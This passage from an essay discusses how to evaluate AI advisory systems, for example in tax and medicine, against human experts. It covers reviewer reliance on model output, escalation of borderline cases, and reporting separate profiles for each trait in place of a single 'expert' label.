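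Another reason to ask for more evidence is that a system can have many more clients than a human adviser. An adviser who misunderstands a rule may give bad advice to a hundred people, while a system with the same misunderstanding could give it to 20,000 before anyone notices.

### Tools, checkers and colleagues

Human advisers use calculators, look up the law and phone colleagues about unusual cases. A system could likewise get its arithmetic from a spreadsheet, current tax rates from a database and corrections from a second model. The model itself may therefore not need to have all of an expert's traits.

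Clients often care only about the quality of the advice, so the company providing it should test the whole arrangement, including any person who reviews the work. The results then apply only to that arrangement, not to the same model with a different reviewer or none.

The company also can't assume that a human reviewer will make up for what the model lacks. In the audit of Kenyan records, 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. The clinicians had the training to reject them, but in 62% of visits they made no changes to their notes after seeing the model's comments. Good advice also went unused in Agweyu and colleagues' trial and in the Oxford trial described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, where people who consulted chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone.

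Someone or something also has to decide when to ask for help. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues suggest accepting a system's output when an evaluation predicts a clear success, rejecting it when the evaluation predicts failure, and sending only borderline cases to a person. This would save a lot of time, but only if the predictions reliably separate successes from failures, and agents' own confidence ratings have often done this poorly. A tax database can provide the rules on travel costs, but it won't help if the system doesn't check whether the client's "business trip" was a holiday.

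### One word or a profile?

The word "expert" is useful for people because training and licensing make it more likely that a person with some of the traits of expertise has the others. It would be just as useful for AI systems if different traits, measured by different methods, correlated strongly across models. A buyer could then check a few traits against qualified people and presume the rest with some confidence. The evidence for such correlations is too mixed so far, so it is safer to report a separate result for each trait.

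A profile of the tax system might show that it prepares returns as accurately as qualified advisers and finds more planted errors, but notices only half as many badly posed questions. It might also include a review of 600 varied cases that found no serious errors, which puts the serious error rate below about 0.5%. Someone with simple accounts could reasonably use this system, but someone who isn't sure what to ask should see a human adviser.

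A company can leave out of a profile the traits on which its system does badly, and many customers will read only the headline. A profile also doesn't establish how well a system must do to count as an expert. A professional body could list the traits that a particular job requires and set a minimum for each, based on how qualified people do on the same tests. It could then let companies use the word "expert" only for the version of a system that met every minimum, and only for that job.
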